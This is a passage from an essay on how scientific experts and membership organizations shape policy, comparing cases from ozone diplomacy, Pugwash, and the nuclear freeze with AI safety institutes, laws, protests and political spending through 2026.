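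The scientists had much less say over which chemicals replaced CFCs. Many companies favored HCFCs, which are chemically similar to CFCs but damage ozone less, and which the 1987 treaty did not regulate. Scientists warned as early as 1988 that one of these, HCFC-22, might soon prove unacceptable, but companies expanded production, and officials in North America and Europe largely ignored such warnings. The governments' later disagreements over HCFCs also followed the companies' product plans. DuPont invested in HCFCs, and the United States resisted phasing them out early. The British company ICI moved faster to a different group of chemicals, and European governments pressed for stricter limits on HCFCs.

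There would have been no treaty in 1987 without the scientists. Governments might still have agreed to one if the prospects for substitutes had been poor, but it would probably have been weaker, and they would have struggled to turn a partial cut into a phase-out.

### Pugwash and nuclear arms control

Scientists who worked on nuclear weapons faced a harder task, because they had to persuade two governments that regarded each other as enemies. In 1957, two years after Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein issued a manifesto against nuclear war, 22 scientists from ten countries met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. The Pugwash conferences that followed brought Soviet and Western scientists together in private. Participants spoke as individuals, but the Soviet members needed official approval to travel, so some Western officials dismissed them as propagandists. However, the Soviet state trusted these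 members enough to send them abroad, so they could also report to its leaders when they came home.

The Americans had connections of their own. Jerome Wiesner attended the Moscow conference in late 1960 and became President Kennedy's science adviser a few weeks later.

One idea that crossed between the two sides was that defenses against nuclear missiles could make both countries less safe, because if one side built a defense, the other would build more missiles to overcome it. American scientists put this argument to their Soviet colleagues at Pugwash meetings from 1964. At first it had little success. When Robert McNamara, the American defense secretary, presented it to the Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin in 1967, Kosygin angrily rejected it because he saw nothing wrong with defending his people. Five years later the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which strictly limited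 such defenses.

In *The emergence of cooperation*, Adler (1992) argues that American arms-control experts played a key part in creating the understanding behind agreements like this one. Adler describes them as several factions that shared some common ground against their intellectual and political rivals. This suggests that an epistemic community needs less agreement than Haas's definition implies.

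The governments also had practical reasons to limit missile defenses, which were extremely expensive and didn't work very well, so they might have reached some agreement without Pugwash. But cost alone doesn't explain why the Soviet government came to accept an argument that its premier had found offensive. The scientists' years of discussion probably helped persuade it.

The Pugwash scientists' work on a nuclear test ban shows the limits of access to governments. The United States would not accept a ban on underground tests without inspections on Soviet territory, because it feared that the Soviet Union would pass off tests as earthquakes. Soviet leaders regarded inspections as spying. At a Pugwash conference in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed automatic earthquake detectors, which would reduce the need for inspectors. The Soviet government took up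 the idea, and in December Nikita Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year. The United States had been asking for eight to ten and would not go below seven. The treaty of 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. The scientists had found a way to narrow the dispute and had brought it to the top of the Soviet government, but they could not get either side to accept the number of inspections the other wanted.

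Matthew Evangelista's book *Unarmed Forces* (1999) attributes much of this uneven record to how each government worked. Soviet power was so concentrated that new ideas had few ways to reach the leadership, but they could become policy quickly once the top leader wanted them. American scientists had many ways to influence policy, but their opponents had just as many chances to block them. In 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests, and the next year he let American scientists set up earthquake detectors near the main Soviet test site, which provided strong evidence that compliance with a test ban could be checked. The Reagan administration had access to the same evidence and had also faced mass pressure from the nuclear freeze campaign, but it continued testing.

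Gorbachev wanted to reduce military spending and would surely have sought agreements with the West anyway. The scientists more plausibly affected which agreements he tried first and how much inspection he would allow.

### The AI Security Institute

Britain's experience with AI fits Haas's sequence unusually well. The shock was the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In April 2023 the government announced a £100 million taskforce, mainly to help Britain build and adopt this kind of AI. In June it chose Ian Hogarth to lead the taskforce. He was a technology investor who had recently written a newspaper essay about the danger of a race to build "God-like AI". He recruited researchers from leading laboratories, and by November the taskforce had become a permanent institute that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities.

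The government had committed the money before it appointed Hogarth, so Britain would probably have had some new AI body without him, but the experts changed its purpose.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, consider the institute highly effective. They point out that it has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, that testers abroad use its software, and that ten other countries have set up similar bodies. The vulnerability count comes from the annual report of the institute's parent department, and finding a flaw doesn't guarantee that a company will fix it. But no government did this work before 2023, and it is hard to see who else in the British government would have started it.

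The institute has no legal power to make companies share their models, so its access depends on the goodwill of both the companies and the American government. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount that in September 2026 the White House asked AI companies to keep new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days. This is a clear example of Haas's warning that the distribution of power between countries limits what experts can achieve. British experts had persuaded their own government, but the companies whose models they needed to test were mostly American.

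Their standing at home has risen. In September the Cabinet Office announced, in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), that Leung would also advise the government's AI taskforce on security. She previously worked on AI policy at OpenAI, and such ties to AI companies make some critics doubt the independence of government-appointed experts.

Two months later the institute's directors briefed Prime Minister Andy Burnham in de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes their warning that "current safety techniques have significant limitations". They also told him that AI systems able to improve themselves without human involvement had come much closer in recent months. On November 30 Burnham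 repeated their conclusion to a parliamentary committee. The Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that he had also created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and put AI safety at the top of the agenda for Britain's G20 presidency. The institute will publish details of new international standards for the G20 to discuss.

The letter was not the only cause. A cyberattack had forced services at the work and pensions ministry offline the week before, and Burnham thought AI had assisted it. He told the committee that Britain had suffered more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days earlier. The government had already put £500 million into a package covering cyber defense, the protection of schools and hospitals, and AI testing.

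A prime minister in this situation would have announced something about cybersecurity whoever his advisers were. Without the institute, he would have been less likely to talk about AI that builds its own successors, or to make human control of AI the main aim of a G20 presidency. Those ideas came largely from the institute, though Burnham also heard about the pace of progress from the companies.

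### The American executive orders

The evidence of influence is weaker in the United States. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest AI models to tell the government what they were training and to share the results of their safety tests. Some order of this kind was likely even without safety researchers, because ChatGPT had made AI a public issue and leading companies had already promised the White House in July that they would test their models. The researchers probably had more effect on the details. For example, the order applied to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, and AI governance researchers had spent years studying computing power as a way to decide whom to regulate.

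President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, in January 2025. The experts had reached Haas's stage of appointments, but they had put much of their program into an order that a new president could revoke alone. The American counterpart of the British institute survived under a new name and with less emphasis on safety, perhaps because the new administration could use its staff and technical work.

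Trump's administration had come in wanting few rules for AI, but it then partly reversed itself and moved toward government testing after Anthropic's new model, Mythos, alarmed it. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) reports that a June 2026 order asks companies to show the government new models for up to 30 days before a wider release. Trump had backed away from an earlier draft, which officials wrote partly in response to Mythos, a model that Anthropic itself had called too dangerous to release to the public.

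This makes it more likely that Washington would eventually have begun some kind of testing, whoever had advised Biden. It also shows how much the terms depend on what the government wants. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explains that the review is voluntary and gives officials no authority to block a release. The White House finalized its framework for the tests in August but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outside experts cannot easily judge the tests without seeing the rules. Later in September, six AI companies signed an accord with Trump, also voluntary, on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026).

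### The EU AI Act

The European Union would have passed an AI law without help from AI safety experts. The European Commission proposed one in April 2021, well before ChatGPT, to regulate uses of AI according to their risk. That draft had no special rules for general-purpose models, which can write, code and answer questions on almost anything, but lawmakers added some later.

Insiders had the most influence on this addition. Transformer credits safety advocates inside regulatory bodies with promoting the Act's requirements for transparency and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weak points). ChatGPT helped them by making the gap in the draft obvious. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed them, arguing that developers of such models should follow voluntary codes instead. The final law of 2024 kept binding duties. Developers of the most capable models must assess and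 reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents, and protect their models against theft.

Governments have since delayed a large part of the Act. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) describes an amendment that took effect in July 2026 and postponed the duties for "high-risk" systems to December 2027 and August 2028. These systems have sensitive uses such as hiring, credit and medical devices. The postponement does not cover the duties on general-purpose models, which belong to a different part of the law and began to apply in August 2025.

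The provisions closest to the concerns of AI safety experts have therefore held up better than the Commission's original plan. This may be due more to who is regulated than to the experts' skill. The duties for the most capable models fall on a handful of companies, most of them American, while the high-risk rules affect businesses across Europe that can complain to their own governments. Writing the duties into a statute also helped, because opponents need a new law to remove them, whereas Trump could revoke Biden's executive order on AI by signing another order.

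### Why the same advice succeeds in one place and fails in another

The clearest difference between success and failure in these cases is whether the government wanted advice. Gorbachev and Reagan could hear from many of the same scientists, and Britain and the United States heard similar warnings about AI. Experts can sometimes make a government want advice, as the ozone chemists did with a discovery, but AI safety experts have mostly waited for an event. ChatGPT, Mythos and the November cyberattack each drew more attention from officials than another policy paper would have. Experts can prepare for such events by having proposals and trained people ready.

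Agreement among experts also matters, but only on the measure under discussion. Adler's arms-control factions disagreed about a great deal but agreed on limiting missile defenses. Similarly, people who disagree about whether to pause AI development can support testing before release. Experts offer governments much less guidance on the larger question of whether people will be able to control AI. The institute's directors told Burnham that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, but added that they "remain highly uncertain". That is honest, but a minister who dislikes their conclusion can easily find an expert who rejects it. Haas observed that politics tends to settle the matter when experts split into factions.

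Even near-unanimous experts can lose to a strong industry, as climate scientists did when an American climate bill failed in 2010. The CFC producers were few, and the largest, DuPont, expected to profit from the replacement. AI companies are also few and divided. Anthropic's chief executive called on governments in September to "pace the frontier", while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backs the industry's political funds, which oppose candidates who don't share their pro-AI agenda. But no AI company has a safer substitute to sell in place of more capable models. The closest equivalent is AI testing and certification, which the British government estimated in 2025 could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. Testing firms would gain from stricter rules, but they are not the companies that would have to slow down, so their support wouldn't split the opposition as DuPont's did.

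Experts also have more influence while few other people care about the subject. In Haas's special issue, John Ikenberry studied the British and American economists who planned the postwar economy, and found that experts could agree only on matters well away from day-to-day politics. AI was such a matter in Britain in early 2023. Burnham told the committee in November 2026 that it was "unbelievable" how quickly AI had grown as an issue since he took office in July. His advisers now have to compete for his attention with companies, campaigners and voters.

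## How membership organizations gain political power

Campaigners and voters rarely know more about AI than a government's own advisers, so their influence comes from making it easier or harder for politicians to stay in office. Members can add to that influence by voting, contacting their legislators as constituents, volunteering, and serving as evidence of wider public opinion.

A single vote has very little influence, so an organization needs members who can persuade others. Suppose a member of parliament won her seat by 2,000 votes. She would lose her lead if 1,000 of her supporters switched to the runner-up. A hundred members could cause this only if each switched and persuaded nine other supporters to do the same. She has a reason to meet them even if she only thinks they might.

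Members who write to or visit legislators have more effect when the contact obviously took effort. Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, advises people worried about AI to approach their representatives in person, because politicians take such visits very seriously. A visit takes a day, so it shows how much the constituent cares, which a form letter sent in ten seconds barely does. A legislator can also infer that for every constituent who visits, many more probably agree but stayed home.

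The larger organization should usually have more influence if votes and signals of opinion matter most, but if contacts and unpaid work matter most, a small group of active members could have more influence than a large, mostly inactive membership.

### Size and leadership in the Sierra Club

The Sierra Club is useful for comparing these possibilities because its hundreds of local groups share the same name, aims and rules. *Leadership, Membership, and Voice* (Andrews, Ganz and colleagues, 2010) reports a study of the club in 2003, when it had 750,000 members, 62 chapters and 343 local groups. Members of each group elect a committee of volunteers to run it. The researchers interviewed 368 committee chairs by telephone, a response rate of 90.6 percent, and 1,624 committee members filled in a long questionnaire. The main results on influence come from about 180 local groups.

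Andrews and colleagues could not observe influence directly, so they measured public recognition, meaning how much officials, the media and the public turned to the group for its views, information or support. Each chair rated six statements about this from 1 to 5, and the average score was 2.7.

Groups with more members did not have more recognition. A favorable setting, with sympathetic officials and strong allies, helped a good deal. But the setting, the number of members and the money from the parent organization together explained only 13 percent of the variation between groups. Adding what the leaders and activists did raised this to 48 percent.

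Groups with twice as many core activists, meaning volunteers who gave at least five hours a week, scored about a quarter of a point higher on recognition. This difference shrank by about half once the analysis accounted for how often each group trained volunteers, held social events and welcomed new members. It disappeared once the analysis also accounted for the officials and other organizations that the group had worked with. Groups that did more lobbying, public education and election work also had more recognition, so activists probably earn it through their work rather than by their numbers alone. Hikes and other outings brought in participants but did not increase recognition.

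The median group had 1,091 members, of whom 27 ever took part in its activities and four were core activists. Doubling the number of core activists was associated with about 40 percent more participants. Doubling the membership was associated with only about 18 percent more, and that relationship weakened after controlling for the number of core activists. Participation was also higher in groups whose committees worked as a team with shared goals, and leaders on those committees reported learning more.

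Andrews and colleagues accept that data from a single year can't show what caused what. Recognition may attract activists. The chairs also rated both their group's recognition and its activity, so optimistic chairs could make the two look related by rating both highly. Han, Andrews and colleagues likewise found in *The Relationship of Leadership Quality to the Political Presence of Civic Associations* that groups with skilled and committed leaders had more political presence, but they used the same 2003 data, so their result is not independent confirmation.

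The finding about size also applies only to local membership. Every group in the study shared the name of a famous national organization, and a local newspaper may call a Sierra Club group with 300 members because the Sierra Club has 750,000. An extra thousand local members seem to add little, but the study can't show how much the national total adds.

### Mobilizing and organizing

Hahrie Han, one of the Sierra Club researchers, later studied why some local chapters involve far more people than others. For her book *How Organizations Develop Activists*, she spent two years with six pairs of chapters from two national associations, one environmental and one of doctors. The chapters in each pair worked on similar issues in similar places and attracted similar people, but one chapter's members were much more active.

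Han told Good Authority, a political science website, that she found chapters seeking influence in three ways. "Lone wolf" chapters relied on information such as legal briefs and research reports. Mobilizing chapters got many people to take one action, such as signing a petition. Organizing chapters developed members into leaders who recruited others. The most active chapters combined mobilizing with organizing. By this classification, most AI safety policy groups are lone wolves, and an online petition like Ekō's is almost entirely mobilizing.

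*What can EA community builders learn from citizen groups*, a summary of Han's book with long extracts, reports that all three of the active environmental chapters held events that combined politics with socializing, such as dinners and bike rides, and that none of the three less active ones did. Volunteers in the active chapters met to phone other members, brought food, and stayed to chat after finishing their calls. They planned events as well as attending them. In one of the less active chapters, a paid staff member tried to make each task easy by writing it out in as much detail as possible, which left volunteers nothing to decide.

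Some of these differences may be results of low participation rather than causes. A chapter that can't attract ten people, for example, has no reason to hold a dinner. Han's field experiments partly resolve this doubt, because organizations that responded to people's own goals, or referred to a shared past and future, got more of them to sign petitions, recruit others and come to meetings. But Han was explaining participation, and her comparison of chapters offers no direct evidence that the busier ones changed more laws.

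Organizing also takes many leaders. The Sierra Club had about 12,500 leadership posts in 2003, or one for every 60 members. In Barack Obama's 2012 campaign, which Han studied with Elizabeth McKenna, 30,000 volunteers led neighborhood teams that brought in 2.2 million others, or about 73 for each leader. The two organizations had little else in common, so the similar ratios give a rough idea of how many people one volunteer can lead.

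### What rain showed about protest

A protest's effect is hard to measure because people protest most where opinion is already moving. A district with a large rally in spring may vote differently the next year, but it might have done so without the rally. In *Do Political Protests Matter?*, Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013) used the weather to get around this problem.

On April 15, 2009, the day American tax returns were due, the Tea Party, a new conservative movement against government spending, held rallies in 542 counties. Between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended. To measure the rallies' political effect, researchers compared places where rain was equally likely at that time of year, counting a place as rainy if at least a tenth of an inch fell that day. Which places stayed dry was a matter of luck. Dry places had larger rallies, so if politics there later moved further to the right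 than in rainy places, the rallies were probably the reason.

For every additional 0.1 percent of the population that protested, or 700 people in a congressional district of 700,000, the Republican share of the vote in the 2010 midterm elections was 1.9 percentage points higher. Members of Congress from districts with larger rallies voted more conservatively, and Democratic members were more likely to retire if their district had been dry on the day of the rallies. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis with rainfall on other dates from 1980 to 2008, and none produced as large an overall effect.

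Madestam and colleagues think the rallies mattered because people met there. Places with larger rallies later had more local activists, more donations and bigger protests the following year. Interviews by Skocpol and Vanessa Williamson support this explanation, since the founders of local Tea Party groups had often met at a rally. Politicians may also have taken the size of the crowds as a sign of what voters thought, but Madestam and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole effect. Dry weather is no evidence of voters' views, and politicians had many better sources of information over the next year and a half, so the effect on their votes should have faded, but it did not.

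Besides reducing attendance, rain probably makes a rally shorter, gloomier and less appealing on television, so the 1.9 points may reflect the effect of a better rally as well as that of 700 more people. The Tea Party also had the support of wealthy national organizations and a major party ready to take up its demands. AI safety campaigners have no such party, and they have held rallies in a few cities rather than in hundreds of counties. They should not expect an effect this large, but they can learn from how people who had attended one rally went on to form groups that kept meeting.

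### Why the climate bill failed

In the summer of 2009, the Tea Party targeted a bill to limit American carbon emissions. The bill would have set up cap and trade, in which the government sets a limit on total emissions that falls over time, and companies trade permits to emit. The House of Representatives passed it that June by 219 to 212. The Senate never voted on it, and the Democratic leader there gave up in July 2010.

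Skocpol (2013), in *Naming the Problem*, traced this failure to how supporters had prepared. They put most of their effort into the US Climate Action Partnership, where the heads of large companies and environmental organizations negotiated a detailed plan. The companies could bargain for generous terms and still oppose the result through their trade associations. The environmental leaders had no alternative to the deal, so they kept making concessions to save it.

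Supporters of the cap-and-trade bill spent heavily to win over the public, but mostly on advertising. One campaign spent about $50 million on ads during the Senate debate and sent some 200 field organizers to 28 states. In its ads, the campaign promised "Better Jobs, Less Pollution, and More Security" but said little about what the bill would do for a family. In a May 2009 poll, only 24 percent of Americans said they understood what cap and trade meant. Opponents told Americans it would cost each family up to $3,100 a year.

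Skocpol compares the climate bill with Obama's health reform, which became law in March 2010. Unions and community groups had built a national network, Health Care for America Now, and each organization on its steering committee contributed two staff members and at least half a million dollars in money or other resources. In January 2010 the Democrats lost the 60th Senate vote they needed to overcome a filibuster. Many of them wanted to drop health reform, but the network's local groups kept pressing them to finish it. Nobody outside Washington was pressing for the climate bill in the same way.

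Supporters of the climate bill usually blamed its failure on the recession or Obama. Skocpol answers that health reform passed in the same recession, and that health reformers made the same complaints about Obama's leadership. Obama had also helped round up House votes for the climate bill months before he did so for health reform.

Her critics still had good points. Grist's *Why the climate bill failed* argues that the bill suffered because Obama put health care first, and that Skocpol underrates the oil companies, which entered the fight in earnest after the House vote and paid for opposition that looked like a popular movement. Columbia Journalism Review reported that Eric Pooley, a historian of the campaign who had since joined the Environmental Defense Fund, thought the strategy was sound but poorly executed. Joseph Romm, a climate blogger, maintained that 51 senators would have voted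 for the bill and that Obama should have forced the use of a procedure requiring only a majority. Skocpol replied in *Learning from the cap and trade debate* that more than two dozen Democrats had voted in April 2009 to rule that procedure out.

Ashwin Rode and a co-author later estimated the effect of lobbying by comparing companies' lobbying spending with the bill's likely effect on their market value. According to *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, a summary from the University of Chicago's energy institute (EPIC), lobbying reduced the bill's chance of becoming law from 55 percent to 42 percent. Companies that expected to lose from the bill spent less than those that expected to gain, but lobbied more effectively.

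Skocpol's comparison is weaker than it first appears. Health reform had already passed the Senate with 60 votes before the Democrats lost their 60th seat, so the network had to push it through one last difficult stage in the House. The climate bill still needed 60 senators, and it split the Democrats by region. Forty-four House Democrats had voted against it, mostly because their states depended on coal or oil. A national network might have won over some Democratic senators from those states, but it is much harder to see how it would have won over the Republicans the bill also needed. Skocpol reports that Senate insiders dismissed the health network's efforts, although she thinks the insiders were wrong.

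The lack of local support was probably one serious cause among several. Luers (2013), who worked at a foundation concerned with global threats, took a similar view and partly blamed donors for funding policy and technical work rather than public engagement. The same imbalance exists in AI safety, where donors have built up research and policy groups for years but organizers are scarce.

### The moratorium on state AI laws

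The climate campaigners needed 60 votes because they wanted to pass a law, and stopping a law is easier. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz tried to keep a version of this moratorium in the Senate's bill by tying it to federal money for broadband. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it.

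The margin overstates the opposition. Two days earlier, Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, had agreed with Cruz on a five-year moratorium with exceptions for laws protecting children and performers. Critics said the exceptions were too weak, and she withdrew from the agreement. Once the moratorium was clearly going to fail, its supporters, including Cruz, also voted against it.

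Most of the pressure came from people who already had power. Forty state attorneys general from both parties, 17 Republican governors and about 260 state legislators wrote to Congress against the moratorium. Child-safety groups opposed it because many of the laws at risk protected children. Tennessee's musicians had a stake because their state had passed a law in 2024 against AI imitations of their voices. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, attacked the moratorium from the right.

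AI safety groups, including Encode, also lobbied against the moratorium and helped its opponents stay in touch with one another. But the membership organizations were tiny in 2025, and the moratorium would probably have failed without them. Governors, for example, object to losing power over AI whether or not they have thought about superintelligence. The vote is therefore better evidence that alliances bring political power than that AI safety's own membership does.

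The dispute continued after the vote, and in December 2025 Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Opponents of a moratorium had kept it out of one bill, but they had no federal law of their own to put in its place.

### Meetings and marches in Britain

ControlAI's work in Britain is an example of what AI safety groups can do on their own. Its staff began by sending unsolicited emails to members of both houses of Parliament. Ben and Severin reported in 2025 that the staff had talked to 70 legislators and that 31 of them had agreed to publicly oppose the development of superintelligence.

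A success rate of 44 percent is impressive for such an unfamiliar demand, and it supports Alfour's view that many politicians have never heard the case. It is a weaker measure of support across Parliament, because legislators who agreed to a meeting were probably more interested than those who ignored the email, and 31 legislators are only about 2 percent of the two houses. Making a public statement is also much less politically risky for a politician than voting against her own party.

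ControlAI's staff sought meetings with legislators without a membership to support them. When Ben and Severin looked at the organization, it had barely begun to build ways of using large numbers of volunteers. They were meanwhile running sessions on PauseAI's chat server where people wrote to their own representatives together. Nobody has published a comparison of the two methods, though one would be easy to make. ControlAI could choose half of its target legislators at random, ask constituents to write to them before its staff did, and count how many in each half agreed to meet.

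Two people attended the first protest by PauseAI's British branch, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023. One of them, Joseph Miller, is now the branch's director. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people signed up within days in September 2026, after news of AI agents hacking companies and a widely reported warning of a 10 percent chance of human extinction by 2030.

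News about AI prompted most of the sign-ups, but alarmed people could join PauseAI because it already existed. PauseAI then had to turn those sign-ups into active members. "Tens of thousands" of sign-ups means at least 20,000. If 20,000 people behaved like members of a typical Sierra Club group, about 500 would ever take part in anything and about 70 would become core activists. PauseAI would also need about 300 volunteer leaders to match the ratios in the Sierra Club and the Obama campaign. Sierra Club members had paid dues of $39 a year, so people who filled in a free form during a frightening week may well be less committed.

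Turnout was somewhat better in November. About 1,000 people joined PauseAI's rally in London on November 21, according to Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*. PauseAI called it its largest ever. Even if everyone there had signed up in September, they would be at most one in twenty of the people who signed up that month. Counties with a Tea Party rally in 2009 had an average of 815 protesters, so a crowd of this size can matter, but the Tea Party held rallies in 542 counties on the same day.

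Two weeks later, on December 5, the environmental group Extinction Rebellion and a newer group, Pull The Plug UK, organized a march of hundreds of people from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street. Some placards read "Stop AI before it stops us", but the marchers also objected to data centers' energy use and called for state controls on the industry's growth. They were a separate crowd with partly different demands, so it would be wrong to count them as PauseAI members.

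The protests' effect on the government is uncertain. On the day of a PauseAI demonstration in September, Louise Haigh, Burnham's deputy, credited insiders when she told a trade union conference that the government must "heed the warnings" of those "at the forefront" of developing AI. Burnham announced his Cabinet committee nine days after the November rally, but also just after a cyberattack and the AI Security Institute's letter, either of which would explain his timing better. The rally may still have helped by making it less strange for a prime minister to talk about human control of AI.

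### Donors and the 2026 midterms

AI safety's most visible political growth in the United States has been in money. By October, AI safety groups and individual donors had spent about $48 million on candidates, according to an Axios analysis of the midterm elections reported in International Business Times' *AI Safety Advocates Are Spending Tens of Millions* (2026). Guardrails Alliance, which tech workers support, had raised $11.7 million through a nonprofit and a super PAC, a fund that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates.

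The AI industry's main fund, Leading the Future, started in 2025 with more than $100 million in backing. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that by mid-October 2026 the fund had spent only $28.4 million and had gone a quarter without a new donation. Comparing AI safety donors with this fund alone leaves out money from other technology companies, such as Meta. But in the first years of the debate, few people would have expected AI safety donors to come anywhere close.

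Donors and members provide different kinds of support. A few hundred AI researchers can give millions of dollars, some of it earned at the companies they want to regulate, without attending a meeting or speaking to a neighbor. In October, Public First, a safety fund that Anthropic backs, gave $3 million to a super PAC supporting Scott Wiener, a California legislator who has long worked on AI safety laws. That money could pay for a lot of advertising but could not supply volunteers who lived in Wiener's district.

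A fund can also win an election without gaining much influence. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law, and he lost the Democratic primary for a seat in Congress. But the winner, Micah Lasher, has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Most of the fund's later spending went to races that were not competitive, so victories there would not show that it had changed anyone's vote. It even spent $200,000 on a congressman who had co-sponsored a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act.

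One of the fund's largest losses was a $25 million donation that OpenAI's Greg Brockman withdrew after the company's staff objected. The donation was more than twice what Guardrails Alliance had raised in total. The staff had leverage because OpenAI would struggle to replace them, and they could use it without a large membership or a campaign fund.

Hashim and Irwin think that Leading the Future failed mainly because voters overwhelmingly want AI regulation. Polls do show this support, but agreeing with a pollster takes even less commitment than donating. Wiblin points out that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but that the issue still isn't extremely important to them. Politicians can safely disappoint voters on an issue that won't decide their vote.

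Polls can still change what candidates are willing to say. In October the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, Abdul El-Sayed, called for a ban on superintelligent AI. A few years earlier that position would have made him look eccentric. Members could make such promises more durable by reminding senators of them after the election.

### Wider concerns and missing groups

Campaigners could make AI matter more to voters by starting with the harms people already notice. Transformer reports that a protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. They held signs calling for a pause in the race to build more powerful AI. Alex McCoy of Humans First thought that protests about jobs, surveillance, children's safety and data centers would draw far more people, and that these issues were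 symptoms of the same problem, a small group of investors and executives whom nobody can hold to account.

McCoy also argued that the people AI has already harmed will fight hardest. They include graduates who can't find work, women whose faces appear in fake pornography, and content moderators in Nairobi who look at disturbing material for a couple of dollars an hour. Few of them belong to AI safety groups. In a 2025 survey by the research group Seismic, women were more than twice as concerned about AI as men, yet few women work in the field, especially in technical jobs. Akshyae Singh, who trains people to make videos about AI safety, grew up in India and doubts that people who have never heard from anyone like him will find solutions that work for him.

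In the same survey, extinction ranked last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group. Advocates of a broad movement conclude that the danger will reach the political agenda only alongside more popular concerns. But Leicht expects that if legislators can satisfy a broad coalition with rules on data centers and child safety, they will leave out extinction, which the fewest people asked them to address.

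The defeat of the moratorium partly supports the advocates' case. Governors, musicians and parents only had to agree to oppose it, and none of them had to give up a demand. Leicht's worry is more serious for a coalition that wants to pass a law, because its members must choose what goes into it.

An organization may not have to resemble the public to influence a government. In the Sierra Club study, half of the local leaders had a graduate degree, and their median age was 54. Their groups still won recognition when they campaigned well. Transformer acknowledges that there are no hard numbers showing that a more diverse AI safety movement would find it easier to pass laws. The better argument for including more kinds of people is that they know things the current members don't. Skocpol recalls an advocate at Harvard who said that carbon limits would "only" raise electricity bills by $25 a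 month. A member who struggled to pay her own bill could have told the advocate how that would sound.

Skocpol advised climate campaigners to build alliances with unions, churches and other organizations that already had members, rather than try to recruit the whole public. AI safety groups have begun to do this, since the American Federation of Teachers and SAG-AFTRA endorsed the same declaration as PauseAI. A union has elected officers, regular meetings and members in almost every legislator's district, which PauseAI would need years to build. But the teachers and actors joined their unions to protect their pay and working conditions, and they will expect help with those in return.

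## What happens to technical demands in a mass movement

Members and allies give a campaign political power, but they have to understand what it wants. A union official must be able to explain the demand to members who joined over pay, and a PauseAI volunteer must be able to fit it on a placard. The American campaign for a nuclear weapons freeze in the early 1980s is a good case for studying how this affects a technical policy. The campaign began with a researcher's four-page paper, and within about two years it had brought nearly a million people to a rally in New York.

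### From a researcher's paper to town votes

Randall Forsberg had worked as an editor at a Swedish peace research institute and was studying for a doctorate in arms control. By 1979 American peace groups were asking only the United States to stop producing nuclear weapons. According to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, Forsberg told them that most Americans would agree with them if the Soviet Union had to stop too. She had wanted to pair the freeze with an end to military intervention abroad, but she dropped that second goal. She explained in Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable* that the goal "had to be simple, effective and bilateral in order to involve people".

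Her paper, *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race*, came out in April 1980 and proposed that both countries stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and the missiles and aircraft designed to carry them. Its reasoning was fairly technical. The two arsenals were roughly equal, but both sides were developing missiles accurate enough to destroy the other's missiles before launch. In a crisis, leaders who feared losing their missiles might fire first. Engineers can't perfect a new missile without test flights, so a ban on tests would stop the most dangerous weapons before anyone built them.

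The National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze* also describes the exceptions the proposal needed. Each side could replace worn-out parts, and could replace an old submarine if the new one carried existing missiles. Supporters suggested three different rules for aircraft that could drop either nuclear or conventional bombs.

The demand that reached voters had lost its exceptions and most of its reasoning, but it gained supporters on both sides of a presidential election. In November 1980, activists in western Massachusetts put a nuclear freeze on the ballot, sooner than the movement's leaders wanted, and it won in 59 of 62 towns. According to Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With*, it passed in 30 of the 33 communities that Ronald Reagan carried that month. In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings voted for a freeze.

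The New York rally on June 12, 1982, was the largest political rally the country had seen. Its organizers paired the demand for a nuclear freeze with a second one, "Fund Human Needs", which probably helped fill Central Park but tied the freeze to an argument about social spending. More than 18 million Americans voted on freeze measures that year, according to a University of Notre Dame article, and 60 percent voted yes.

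Some of this growth weakened the campaign's local organization. In California, supporters spent about $2 million on advertising and won by 52 percent to 48. One activist complained that the money hadn't built a network able to produce a hundred letters at short notice. Supporters also claimed that the freeze had won Democrats 20 to 30 seats in the House. Democrats gained 26 seats in all, during a deep recession, so the claim attributes almost none of the gain to the economy.

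### What Congress did to the freeze

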